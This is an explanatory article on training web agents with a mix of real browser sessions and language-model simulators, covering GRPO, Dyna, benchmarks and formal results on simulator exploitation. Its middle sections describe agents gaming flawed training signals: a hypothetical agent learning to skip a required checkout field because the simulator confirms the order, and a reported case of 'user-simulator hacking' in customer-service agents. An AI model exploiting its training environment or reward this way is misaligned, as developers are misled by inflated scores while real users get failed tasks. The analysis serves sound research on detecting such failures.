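# Mixing real and simulated experience when training web agents

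## What is combined when real and simulated web experience are mixed?

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a browser by choosing clicks, typing and navigation. Developers train such agents partly through practice, in which the agent attempts a task, a check determines whether it succeeded, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. Practice in a real browser is slow and costly, and on a live site the agent can spend someone's money or delete someone's data. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups therefore moved part of the practice into a simulator, a model that predicts the next page, and often the reward, after each action. Many papers call it a world model. Mistakes made in a simulator don't affect real sites, but some of the pages it predicts are wrong.

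In mixed training, an agent gets much of its practice in a simulator, and real browser sessions limit the damage from the simulator's errors. Methods differ in how much real experience they use and what they use it for. Most published experiments train open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, well below the strongest agents of late 2026. Their scores are useful for comparing training methods but are weak evidence of what the best web agents can do.

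### One purchase, in a browser and in a simulator

Suppose the task is to order a particular fax machine from an online shop. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built a shop where an agent can try this. It is a working site with about 90,000 products, based on the e-commerce platform Adobe Magento, and researchers run it on their own machines. The agent can read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline that gives every relevant element's role, text and properties. On a product listing, the part that matters here looks roughly like this:

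```
[1744] link 'HP ... Fax Machine (Renewed)'
[1749] StaticText '$279.49'
[1757] button 'Add to Cart'
```

The agent uses the numbers to refer to elements. When it outputs `click [1757]`, the browser performs the click, the shop's software records the item in its database, and the site returns a new page with a new tree. The agent continues through the checkout and ends with a stop action. A program then checks whether the order exists, and the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Depending on the task, Zhou and colleagues' checking programs query the site's database, call its programming interface or read an element of a page.

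The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which reads the instruction and the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. A rollout is one attempt, from the first page to the last action, and a real rollout runs in an actual browser. A terminal reward arrives only at the end, so it doesn't show which clicks helped. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes the typical terminal reward as 1 on completion and 0 at every earlier step, over rollouts of 50 to 200 steps.

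In a simulated rollout, the agent starts from the same page and outputs the same click, but the click goes to another language model. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, trained a model to play this role. It receives the current tree and the action, describes what should change (for example, the cart count rises from 0 to 1), and then writes the next tree with that change applied. They trained it only on the descriptions of changes, because consecutive pages are mostly identical and a model gains little from learning to copy them. The agent reads the generated page and acts again, so from the second step on, the simulator works from its own earlier output. No database stores the cart's contents, so the fax machine stays in the cart only as long as the model keeps including it in the text it generates. At the end, a model judges whether the rollout completed the task and assigns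 0 or 1.

Some simulators return a short description of the next page, while others return the whole page. An appendix to *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) compares three simulators' predictions for a click on the catalog button of a shop's administration site. The paper's own simulator returned a short description of the catalog section opening. WebDreamer, which prompts a general-purpose language model, returned a sentence about a product list gaining more columns, which is odd because the click was made from the home page. WebWorld returned a full tree with links, addresses and element numbers. A sentence may be enough to compare candidate actions before taking one, but training on whole rollouts requires a page the agent can click on next. *WebEvolver* (2025) includes prompts for both purposes, one asking for a short description of the next page and the other for its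 accessibility tree.

Real and simulated experience can differ in how success is checked as much as in the pages, and the check on real pages is not always strict. *Explorer* (2025), a method for collecting web sessions, uses a judge prompt that counts a product in the cart as success even if the purchase is still pending, presumably to avoid making real purchases. A rollout that stops at the cart earns a reward of 1 under that prompt but 0 from a program that looks for an order.

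### How a reward changes the policy

Most current methods for training these agents are policy-gradient methods. They estimate the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ so that the expected reward J rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step t, $H_t$ is the history of pages and actions up to that point, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking that action. The factor $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it.

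"Better than expected" requires some expectation to compare with. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to supply it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many web-agent papers now use. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

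$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight rollouts of the fax machine task end in an order, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. In the basic form of GRPO, everything the policy generated during a successful rollout receives the same +1.73, including any unnecessary steps before checkout. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from comparing the rollouts.

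*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out the case where rewards are 0 or 1. The advantage of a success is then √((1 − p) / p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. One success among eight gets +2.65, more than either success got in the example. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. The bias matters when the reward comes from a simulator. If the simulator wrongly marks one rollout as complete and the other seven fail, the false success gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

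GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares the probability of each piece of output under the new policy with its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts, and clips the effect of large changes. The calculation assumes that the group came from a recent version of the policy being trained.

### Sutton's Dyna loop

Mixing real and modelled experience is much older than language-model agents. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna, a class of systems in which a single process works alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world. In outline the loop runs as follows:

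1. Act in the real environment with the current policy.
2. Record what each action led to, and learn from the result by trial and error.
3. Update the model so that it predicts the recorded results better.
4. Improve the policy on experience that the model generates.
5. Go back to the real environment with the improved policy, and repeat.

Sutton demonstrated the idea on a navigation task, where one Dyna system learned by trial and error, learned its model and planned routes at the same time. The abstract of the 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* allows for planning with "ofttimes incorrect world models". Such errors are tolerable because step 5 returns to the real environment. If the policy learns a habit in step 4 that works only in the model, the next round of real actions exposes it, and the model then trains on what really happened.

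A learned model can work well when combined with real play but poorly as the only place to train a policy. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five agents that alternate between real play, model learning and policy improvement. They then froze each agent's final model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, with no real play. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. In the real game, the original Simulus agent scored 20.8, while the policy trained in its frozen model scored −11.6. For STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21.0.

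Lu and colleagues suspected that constant updating had been compensating for the models' faults, so they froze the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. Two of the five agents got worse and a third showed a weaker effect, but Simulus did not get worse and STORM showed no consistent pattern. Updating therefore explains part of the gap. The main comparison uses one training run per agent, in a pixel-based game, and its results are only suggestive for web pages.

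### Expert trajectories and fresh real rollouts

In Sutton's loop, all the real experience comes from the policy being trained, but much of what recent papers call "real data" comes from other sources. An expert trajectory is a stored successful session that another agent or a person produced earlier. A fresh real rollout is a session that the current policy runs in a browser during training. Ding and colleagues mix simulated rollouts with expert trajectories from an existing dataset, NNetNav, and their method runs no live sessions during training.

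Expert trajectories and fresh rollouts both contain real pages, but they carry different information. An expert trajectory shows a path through the shop that worked, but only a fresh rollout shows what the shop returns after the wrong clicks this particular policy tends to make. Expert trajectories are also harder to use in GRPO because they did not come from a recent version of the policy, but developers can reuse them indefinitely at almost no cost. Every fresh rollout needs its own browser session and becomes less representative as the policy changes.

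*DeepSeekMath* reports a small related experiment on mathematics problems. One version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on correct answers from the starting model, and the other on correct answers from the current model as training progressed. The two versions did about equally well early on, when the starting and current models still gave similar answers, but the version trained on up-to-date answers later did clearly better. The older answers also came from the model rather than an expert, so the comparison isolates the effect of using up-to-date answers and doesn't show how much a good demonstration is worth.

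### Five roles for real experience

Real sessions can enter a mixed method at five points, and a method may use any combination of them.

| Role | What the real experience does | Are stored sessions enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the simulator | A model learns from recorded pages and actions to predict the next page | Yes |
| Joining the batch | The policy trains on real trajectories next to simulated ones | Yes, but fresh rollouts add the policy's own mistakes |
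| Correcting the simulator | The simulator trains further as the policy changes | Rarely, since the policy moves on to pages the old sessions missed |
| Supplying reward | An outcome in a real browser decides whether an attempt succeeded | Only for the sessions already stored |
| Testing progress | Developers run the agent in a browser and count its successes | No |

Building a simulator can take a lot of real experience before the policy starts training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, reports that 1.06 million real web trajectories were collected for WebWorld. It also describes a study in which simulators of closed text games stopped improving after about 20,000 trajectories, while a simulator of a shopping site was still improving at 70,000. In a paper, "no real environment" may therefore mean only that no browser runs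 while the policy trains. Li and colleagues use this sense when they classify DreamGym, a method that trains agents on a simulator's predicted pages and rewards.

The real share is the fraction of the training batch made up of real trajectories. Adding these trajectories to the batch does not change the simulator, so a policy can train on thousands of real sessions while the simulator keeps making the same mistake about a checkout page. Correcting that mistake requires training the simulator further. In *WebEvolver*, as Li and colleagues describe it, each round uses successful trajectories to train both the policy and the simulator, and the updated simulator then generates pages for the next round.

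Ding and colleagues describe fine-tuning DynaWeb's simulator for one epoch on stored sessions and mention no step that updates it while the policy learns, although Li and colleagues place DynaWeb among the methods whose simulator evolves with the agent. Ding and colleagues report using real experience to train the simulator, to supply part of the policy's training batch, and to test the resulting agent.

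Developers can use the same program for rewards and testing. For example, the program that checks for the fax machine order can produce a reward for updating the policy or a test result that only measures the policy's performance. Test results affect training indirectly if developers use them to decide when to stop training or which version of the agent to keep. The usual measure is the success rate, the percentage of tasks that the program marks as complete.

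### Live sites and hosted copies

Many of the results in this field come from four benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on hosted copies of common kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a store's administration pages, and each task has its own outcome check. WebArena-Lite is a subset of these tasks on the same sites. WebVoyager has 643 open-ended tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. WebShop is a hosted, purpose-built shop with product data from Amazon. In their comparison of benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues credit WebShop with interaction and outcome checks but not with a realistic environment.

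An order placed on a hosted copy of a website harms nobody. Researchers can undo it by deleting the running copy and starting a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute in WebArena. Live sites cannot be reset, and they change or disappear between experiments. Ding and colleagues had to drop WebVoyager tasks whose sites their test machines could no longer reach, and they averaged two runs made at about the same time. Their WebVoyager scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of other groups.

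*WebOperator* (2025) describes WebArena as a web simulator, and Ding and colleagues likewise call its environments simulated. Both mean that the sites are copies. For the purposes of training, though, a rollout in WebArena counts as real, because the pages come from working software with a database behind it. When the agent clicks "Add to Cart", the shop's own code determines what happens next.

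## How does an agent come to exploit a simulator's errors?

Suppose the shop in the fax machine example requires a phone number at checkout. If the agent clicks "Place Order" with the field empty, the real site shows the form again with an error message. But the simulator learned from recorded sessions in which people and agents had completed the form, so a click on "Place Order" almost always led to a confirmation page. It therefore generates a confirmation page even when the phone number is missing. The model that judges the rollout assigns a reward of 1 based on that page.

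Training can teach the policy to exploit this error. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts in the simulator, filling in the phone number field in four and leaving it empty in the other four. One of the attempts with a phone number fails because of a typing mistake, while all four without one succeed. The table gives the average advantages under GRPO, and what the same eight attempts would have earned in the real shop.

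| | Field filled in | Field left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: successes | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Simulator: average advantage | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Real shop: successes | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Real shop: average advantage | +0.77 | −0.77 |

The update in the simulator makes the agent less likely to type the phone number, whereas the same attempts in the real shop would have made it more likely. After enough simulated updates, the agent leaves the field empty every time. All eight attempts then earn the same reward, so the simulator provides no signal that could lead the agent to type the number again. The success rate is now 100% in the simulator and 0% in the real shop.

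### Random error, drift and exploitation

Some simulator errors add noise to training without giving the agent anything to exploit. Suppose a simulator returns a server error in 5% of rollouts, whatever the agent does. Every policy's success rate falls by the same proportion, so the better policy still scores higher. Developers can average out this random prediction error by running more simulated rollouts. But if the server error occurs in 5% of steps instead, a careful policy that takes more steps will fail more often because of it than a hasty one.

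Drift begins when the policy changes and the agent reaches pages that are missing from the recorded sessions behind the simulator. Suppose the agent starts narrowing its searches with a filter panel that was never opened in those sessions. The simulator has no data on what the panel does, so its output is a guess that may help the agent, hinder it or make no difference. Fixing this requires recordings of the real panel, because more rollouts in the same simulator add no information about it.

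Exploitation occurs when optimization favors the simulator errors that raise the reward. The empty phone field is one of many wrong predictions, but it raises the reward, so training steers the policy towards it. More simulated training then makes the agent worse in reality while its simulated score improves. Drift often comes first, since the largest errors tend to be on pages that the recorded sessions missed. Once one of those errors raises the reward, exploitation keeps the policy on those pages.

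Simulator exploitation, as the term is used here, requires a policy change that raises the agent's score in the simulator and lowers its score in the real browser. A low real score alone doesn't show exploitation, because the agent may have learned little from noisy training or met pages that the simulator had depicted badly.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy π when the real environment T supplies the pages, with later rewards discounted, and let $J_{T'}(\pi)$ be the same quantity when the simulator T′ supplies them. The pair T and T′ is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

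$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In the checkout example, π fills in the field and π′ leaves it empty. If we ignore the discount, π scores 0.75 in both the shop and the simulator. π′ scores 0 in the shop but 1 in the simulator, so the simulator wrongly ranks it above π.

The definition depends only on the order of the scores, so a simulator can misjudge every policy's score and still be safe if it ranks the policies correctly. One of the paper's numerical examples has three states and two actions, and compares policies that differ only in how often they choose the first action. The simulator in this example mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance. Its largest error in any transition was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it ranked all of these policies correctly.

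In the same set of examples, larger errors were not always more exploitable, because exploitability depended on which actions the errors favoured. A simulator with a worst error of 0.81 allowed a reversal of at most 0.66 units of reward, while one with a worst error of 0.64 allowed a reversal of 4.35 units.

Researchers described policies that exploit a model's errors as early as the 1990s, and the term "model exploitation" dates from around 2018. Model exploitation is closely related to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on a flawed reward function. In pure simulator exploitation, the reward function is correct but the simulator mispredicts the consequences of the agent's actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking with a suitably chosen reward, but that the reverse is not always possible. Simulators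 for web agents often predict both the pages and the reward, so a policy can exploit errors in either.

### Why a reversed pair almost always exists

The paper's main theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists under three conditions. First, the environment and the simulator must each be non-trivial, meaning that some policies score higher than others. Second, the two must be non-equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all policies identically, ties included. Third, the set of available policies must contain an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to that policy's in every state.

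The theorem shows that if a simulator's ranking of policies differs from the real one at all, it reverses the order of at least one pair. This is a stronger result than the definition of non-equivalent models, which only requires them to disagree about some pair. Two policies might tie in the simulator, for example, while one of them is better in reality. A simulator that only missed such differences would be crude but safe, and the theorem rules out that case.

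The proof uses gradients, which policy-gradient training also estimates. At any given policy, one direction of change raises the real score fastest, and one raises the simulated score fastest. If the two directions differ, some small adjustment raises the simulated score and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. Avoiding this everywhere requires the two directions to coincide at every policy where both exist, and the paper proves that the environment and simulator then rank all policies identically.

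The theorem doesn't show that training will find a reversed pair. Training in the simulator follows the direction that raises the simulated score fastest. A small step in that direction also raises the real score as long as it is less than 90 degrees from the direction that raises the real score fastest. The two directions may well stay that close for a long time while the agent learns to search for the product and reach the cart. Exploitation starts when most of the gain still available in the simulator comes from skipping the phone number. This is a reason to expect it late in training, after the agent has already learned something useful in the simulator.

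Restricting training to good policies doesn't remove the problem. The theorem still holds if the only policies allowed are those that score within some small margin of the best achievable, or those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. It doesn't cover a finite list of policies, such as ten saved versions of an agent, which a simulator might rank correctly. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for any finite list of policies, a reward function has some imperfect but safe substitute under mild conditions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the equivalent claim about simulators. The counterexample matters more for theory than for practice, because every possible simulator ranks its three policies correctly.

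Web agents also fit the theorem's assumptions only loosely. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the policy sees the whole state, but a web agent sees a page and not the database behind it. The open-subset condition also requires that training be able to adjust the agent's choices on each page independently, which it can't do because a language model uses the same parameters on every page. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect reversed pairs, but not a proof about any particular web simulator.

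### The safe horizon

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher by more than ε in the simulator and the other scores higher by more than ε in the real environment. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end of the task, a tolerance of 0.2 excludes any reversal in which the real success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

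The amount of reversal that is possible depends on the simulator's accuracy and on how much weight later rewards carry. Accuracy enters as δ, the largest total variation distance between the simulator's and the environment's predictions for any state and action. Total variation distance is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The weight of later rewards enters through the discount γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no reversal larger than ε can occur while the effective horizon is at most

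$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The derivation starts from a known bound on how far one policy's simulated score can be from its real score. With h for the effective horizon, that gap is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

A reversal larger than ε in both directions requires the scores of the two policies to be wrong by more than 2ε in total. Neither can be wrong by more than B, so such a reversal is impossible unless B is larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the formula. With a tolerance of 0.2, it yields these horizons:

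| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon H | Matching discount γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14.7 steps | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 steps | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 3.2 steps | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 steps | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2 steps | 0.17 |

For small errors, the horizon grows roughly with the square root of 1/δ, so doubling it requires cutting the error to about a quarter. Hu and colleagues describe 50 to 200 steps as typical for agents on graphical interfaces, which is far longer than any horizon in the table. An effective horizon of 50 would require a worst-case error of about 0.00008.

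The 5.1 in the table is a value of H, the discounted horizon, which is different from simulated length, the number of steps a simulator may invent in one rollout. It therefore doesn't mean that simulating five clicks is safe. At a discount of 0.80, a rollout can continue for 20 steps, but a reward at the end counts for only about 1% of its full value. A developer who wants an order placed at step 20 to matter needs a discount much closer to 1, and a horizon that long is safe only with a much better simulator.

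δ is the simulator's error on the worst state and action anywhere in the environment, whereas developers usually measure its error rate on a test set of recorded sessions. A simulator can therefore predict 99% of the test pages correctly and still have a large δ. In the checkout example, the real shop always rejects the order with the empty field and the simulator always confirms it. These outcomes never match, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1.2 steps, however accurate the simulator is on every other page. A test set drawn from successful sessions may not include any orders with the empty field.

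The worst-case measure also makes the formula's bound too high for most simulators. The bound can't be improved in general, because the paper constructs a two-state environment that reaches it exactly. But in the three-state examples, at a discount of 0.9, the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, while the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. Estimating δ for a live website would also mean checking every action on every page, so the formula is more useful for explaining why long simulated tasks are risky than for setting a limit on them.

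### DreamGym's guarantee

A developer might settle for something weaker than the absence of reversals, namely an assurance that a particular update in the simulator also improves the agent in reality. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, prove a theorem of this kind for their method, DreamGym. If an update changes the policy from π to π′, the real improvement satisfies

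$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi') - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\ge\; G - K - 2\left(\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon_P\right).$$

G is the estimated gain inside the simulator, and K is a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. In the last term, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $\varepsilon_R$ is the worst error in the predicted reward, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the worst error in the predicted next page, the same as δ in the safe horizon. The factor of 2 is there because the simulator may overrate the new policy and underrate the old one. If G exceeds both penalties, the theorem guarantees that the agent does not get worse in reality.

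Plausible numbers show how demanding this condition is. Take a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1, perfect reward predictions and a worst-case page error of 1%. The last term is then

$$2 \times \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 1}{(0.1)^2} \times 0.01 = 3.6.$$

DreamGym uses a terminal reward of 0 or 1, so no policy can improve by more than 1. Even if an update took the agent from certain failure to certain success in simulation, the theorem would guarantee only that its expected reward in the real environment would fall by no more than 2.6. That reward can't fall by more than 1, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible outcome.

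The penalty is large partly because the proof allows a reward of 1 at every step, which could add up to a return of 10 at this discount. DreamGym gives a reward only at the end of a task, which limits the return to 1. With that limit, the same proof gives a penalty for page errors of 0.36, which a large simulated gain could exceed if the policy changed only slightly. The limit isn't enough for long tasks. At a discount of 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps, even the reduced penalty is 3.96, well above the maximum return of 1.

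Chen and colleagues take a more optimistic view of their theorem. They argue that a simulator needs accurate rewards and transitions that are consistent with the domain, but doesn't have to reproduce the original environment in detail. They also write that both errors can be very small in practice. DreamGym does remove many harmless differences by dropping irrelevant page structure, such as headers and tags. But total variation distance is a strict measure of fidelity. If the real next page is certain and the simulator always predicts a slightly different one, the error is 1, even when the difference doesn't affect the task. Their direct evaluation of the simulator was to have GPT-4o score 100 trajectories from 0 to 2 for consistency, diversity, informativeness and hallucination, and those scores don't estimate $\varepsilon_P$.

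Training can succeed even when the theorem guarantees nothing about the outcome. DreamGym's agents did about as well on WebShop as agents trained on real rollouts, although the theorem can't explain that result.

### The errors available to exploit

How much an agent can exploit depends on where simulators go wrong, which two recent benchmarks measured directly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven large language models predict the effect of a single tool call in small software environments, such as a booking system or a fund manager's records. In each of the 400 test cases, the model was given the complete current state, the call and the code that would carry it out, and had to predict the message returned to the agent and every change to the stored data. The correct answers came from running the code.

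The models got the stored state right in 99 to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but they got the complete state right in only 10 to 23% of cases when it changed something. Accuracy was 36 to 72% for a single change and 0 to 4% for five. It was somewhat higher for some larger updates, mainly because those were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

The more worrying errors were the ones an agent could not notice. In cases with at least three changes where the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still returned exactly the right message 50 to 64% of the time. In one case, checking a one-time password should have updated five stored values. Six of the seven models returned the correct message, but none produced the correct state. Similarly, a simulated shop could report that an item is in the cart when the cart has not changed, and the mistake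 may surface several pages later or never.

These figures probably overstate how common harmful errors are. Liu and colleagues required the whole state to match exactly, and some values, such as the time at which a password was verified, depend on a clock that the model couldn't read. They also ran the models without extended reasoning in the main comparison. But the test was in one respect easier than simulating the web, because a web simulator usually has only the earlier pages to work from. Every test case also started from the correct state, so the benchmark does not measure how errors build up over a rollout.

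It does offer a small test of the checkout problem. In 20 of the cases, the environment should have rejected the call, and all seven models correctly left the stored data unchanged. But in one of these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned "Workout scheduled successfully" for a request that the real program had refused. A judge that read only the message could have counted that as a success. The model made this error even though its prompt included the code, with the rule that caused the rejection, whereas a web simulator would have to know from its training that the phone number is required.

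*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 simulators of mobile apps to see what happens when a simulator continues from its own earlier output. Some simulators produced images of the next screen, and others produced web code that a program turns into an image. For 500 recorded sessions, each simulator began with the real first screen and then generated one screen for every recorded action. The main measure was the share of recorded actions that could be carried out before the first one failed, for instance because the button it needed was missing.

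The screens looked much better than they worked. The best simulator on this measure, GPT Image 2, scored 99.9 out of 100 for usability but only 16.7 for progress through the recorded actions, equivalent to two steps of a 12-step session. Flux.2-dev, an image generator, scored 94.1 for usability and 0 for progress. Giving a simulator some of its earlier screens and actions helped it stay consistent without making it much more useful. Code2World, a specialized simulator, improved from 21.7 to 38.0 for preserving context but only from 9.1 to 9.5 for progress.

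Fu and colleagues also classified 200 failed rollouts from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2 by their main cause. About 42% failed because the simulator lacked knowledge of how an app or the phone behaves. In about 33%, an early mistake grew as the simulator built on it. In about 25%, the simulator lost something already established, such as a saved item, typed text or the identity of the current app. The categories overlap, since a gap in knowledge often causes the first mistake.

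In a separate test of 200 tasks, an agent chose its own actions on the generated screens. With GPT-5.5 as the simulator, the agent reached an average of 70.9% of the milestones, counted in order, although the same simulator had supported only 15.3% of the recorded actions. The measures and tasks differ, so the gap has no single explanation. But an agent that chooses its own actions can adapt to an invented screen, whereas a recorded action fails if its button has moved or disappeared. GPT-5.5 was also the agent and the judge, which may have favoured its own screens. Good progress inside a simulator is therefore weak evidence that the same actions would work on a real phone. Neither benchmark involved training an agent, so the results show errors that training could exploit, but they don't show that this happens.

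### An agent that overfitted to its simulated user

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed training go wrong in a way that resembles exploitation. Their agents handle customer-service requests by talking to a user and changing records in a database. The database was working software and the reward came from comparing its contents with the correct result, so neither relied on a language model's predictions. Only the user was simulated, by the large language model DeepSeek-V3.2, which made requests and answered the agent's questions.

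Zeng and colleagues varied how predictable the customer was by changing the language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording. At low temperatures, the model gives nearly the same reply each time. They trained one 32-billion-parameter agent with the customer at a temperature of 0.1 and another with the customer at 1.0. They then tested both agents at intervals, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had trained with.

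The agent trained with the predictable customer learned faster and earned higher training rewards. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked at around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 it stayed high throughout. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

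Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the predictable customer. The agent may instead have become so used to one customer's style that it handled another's badly, which would also fit the scores. The experiment comes close to meeting the formal definition of exploitation, since further training kept the score high with one customer and lowered it with the other. But the second customer was also a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would have done with people.

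The result matters for web agents because a reliable reward did not prevent the problem. The database check showed whether the agent had changed the right records, but not whether it had succeeded only because the customer was unusually easy to steer. An agent trained on generated pages could likewise come to depend on patterns in the simulator's output, such as the right product always appearing first in the search results, even if a perfect judge assigned the reward.

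Raising the temperature made the simulated customer harder to overfit. Zeng and colleagues also propose using several models as customers and having them interrupt or make mistakes. Other defences include ensembles of simulators and penalties for entering situations in which the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Developers still need a way to tell whether a defence has worked, because in this experiment choosing by training reward would have selected the wrong agent, and the decline became visible only when a different model played the customer.

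## Can an agent be trained well without any real rollouts?

Exploitation theory suggests that a policy trained only in a simulator will eventually learn something false. Yet several agents trained this way improved on real tests, and two of them beat similar agents that had trained in the real environment. All of them still depended on real data, which developers had used earlier to train the simulator or supply example tasks, and the final test again required a real environment. These experiments can therefore show only whether the policy itself needs to interact with real pages during training.

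### The case for staying in the simulator

The usual argument for avoiding real rollouts is that web pages can be slow and some actions can't be undone. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also lists rate limits and sites that block automated visitors. A simulator avoids all of these problems, and one simulator can train many agents. If recorded sessions already contain what an agent needs to know about checkout pages, sending every new policy back to a real shop collects the same information again.

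Developers can also rewind a simulator. In a real shop, trying several endings from the same checkout page would mean resetting the site after every order. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses rewinding to search through possible sessions. At each step the agent proposes at least three actions, the simulator predicts the page each would produce, and a reward model scores the results. The search then returns to the most promising pages and tries other continuations. Some failed branches also become training examples, which show the agent making a mistake, recognizing it and going back.

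A more ambitious argument is that agents can learn more from a simulator than from the environment it imitates. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, value simulation mainly for the control it gives them. With written instructions, they can make their simulator return intermittent errors, split results over several pages or let a batch operation fail halfway. A working environment rarely produces such problems on demand. If this is right, an exact copy of the real environment isn't the best place to train.

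Published comparisons disagree on whether an agent can be trained well without real rollouts. DreamGym's agents did well on some tests without them, while DynaWeb's agent benefited from real trajectories in its training batch. The theory that agents learn to exploit a simulator's errors doesn't rule out training only in simulation, because training may stop before exploitation begins. A fair comparison in which real practice produced the better agent would be stronger evidence against simulation-only training.

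### Training in a simulated office

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct comparisons. Their method, Simia-RL, replaces the environment with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They tested it on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks in applications such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. The model received a description of the tools, the format of their responses, the session so far and one sample trajectory. It made up a response to each of the agent's actions and assigned a reward of 1 or 0 at the end.

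Li, Inan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 30,000 synthetic trajectories. Language models wrote these based on 76 single-application tasks and o4-mini's solutions to them. The researchers then trained the agent for 64 steps of GRPO on single-application tasks, with 16 attempts per task. Finally, they tested it in the real OfficeBench on tasks that require two or three applications.

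| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then practice in the real OfficeBench | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then practice in the simulated OfficeBench | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Simulated practice added about 7 points on both sets of OfficeBench tasks, while real practice added 3.0 and 1.3. Nearly all the OfficeBench scores in the paper correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51 and 55, so the simulator-trained agent probably solved only about two more tasks than the agent trained on real practice in the first set and three more in the second. Another training run could plausibly put real practice ahead.

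Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the advantage to richer feedback. When an action fails, the real OfficeBench returns a short, fixed error message. In their example, the simulator returned a message that a proposed event overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent changed its plan and earned the reward. The explanation is plausible, but one case can't establish it. The simulator model, o4-mini, solves 86.3% of the two-application tasks and 70.9% of the three-application ones, so the agent was getting advice from a much stronger model. Some of the gain may have come from this advice, which could be given without a simulated office.

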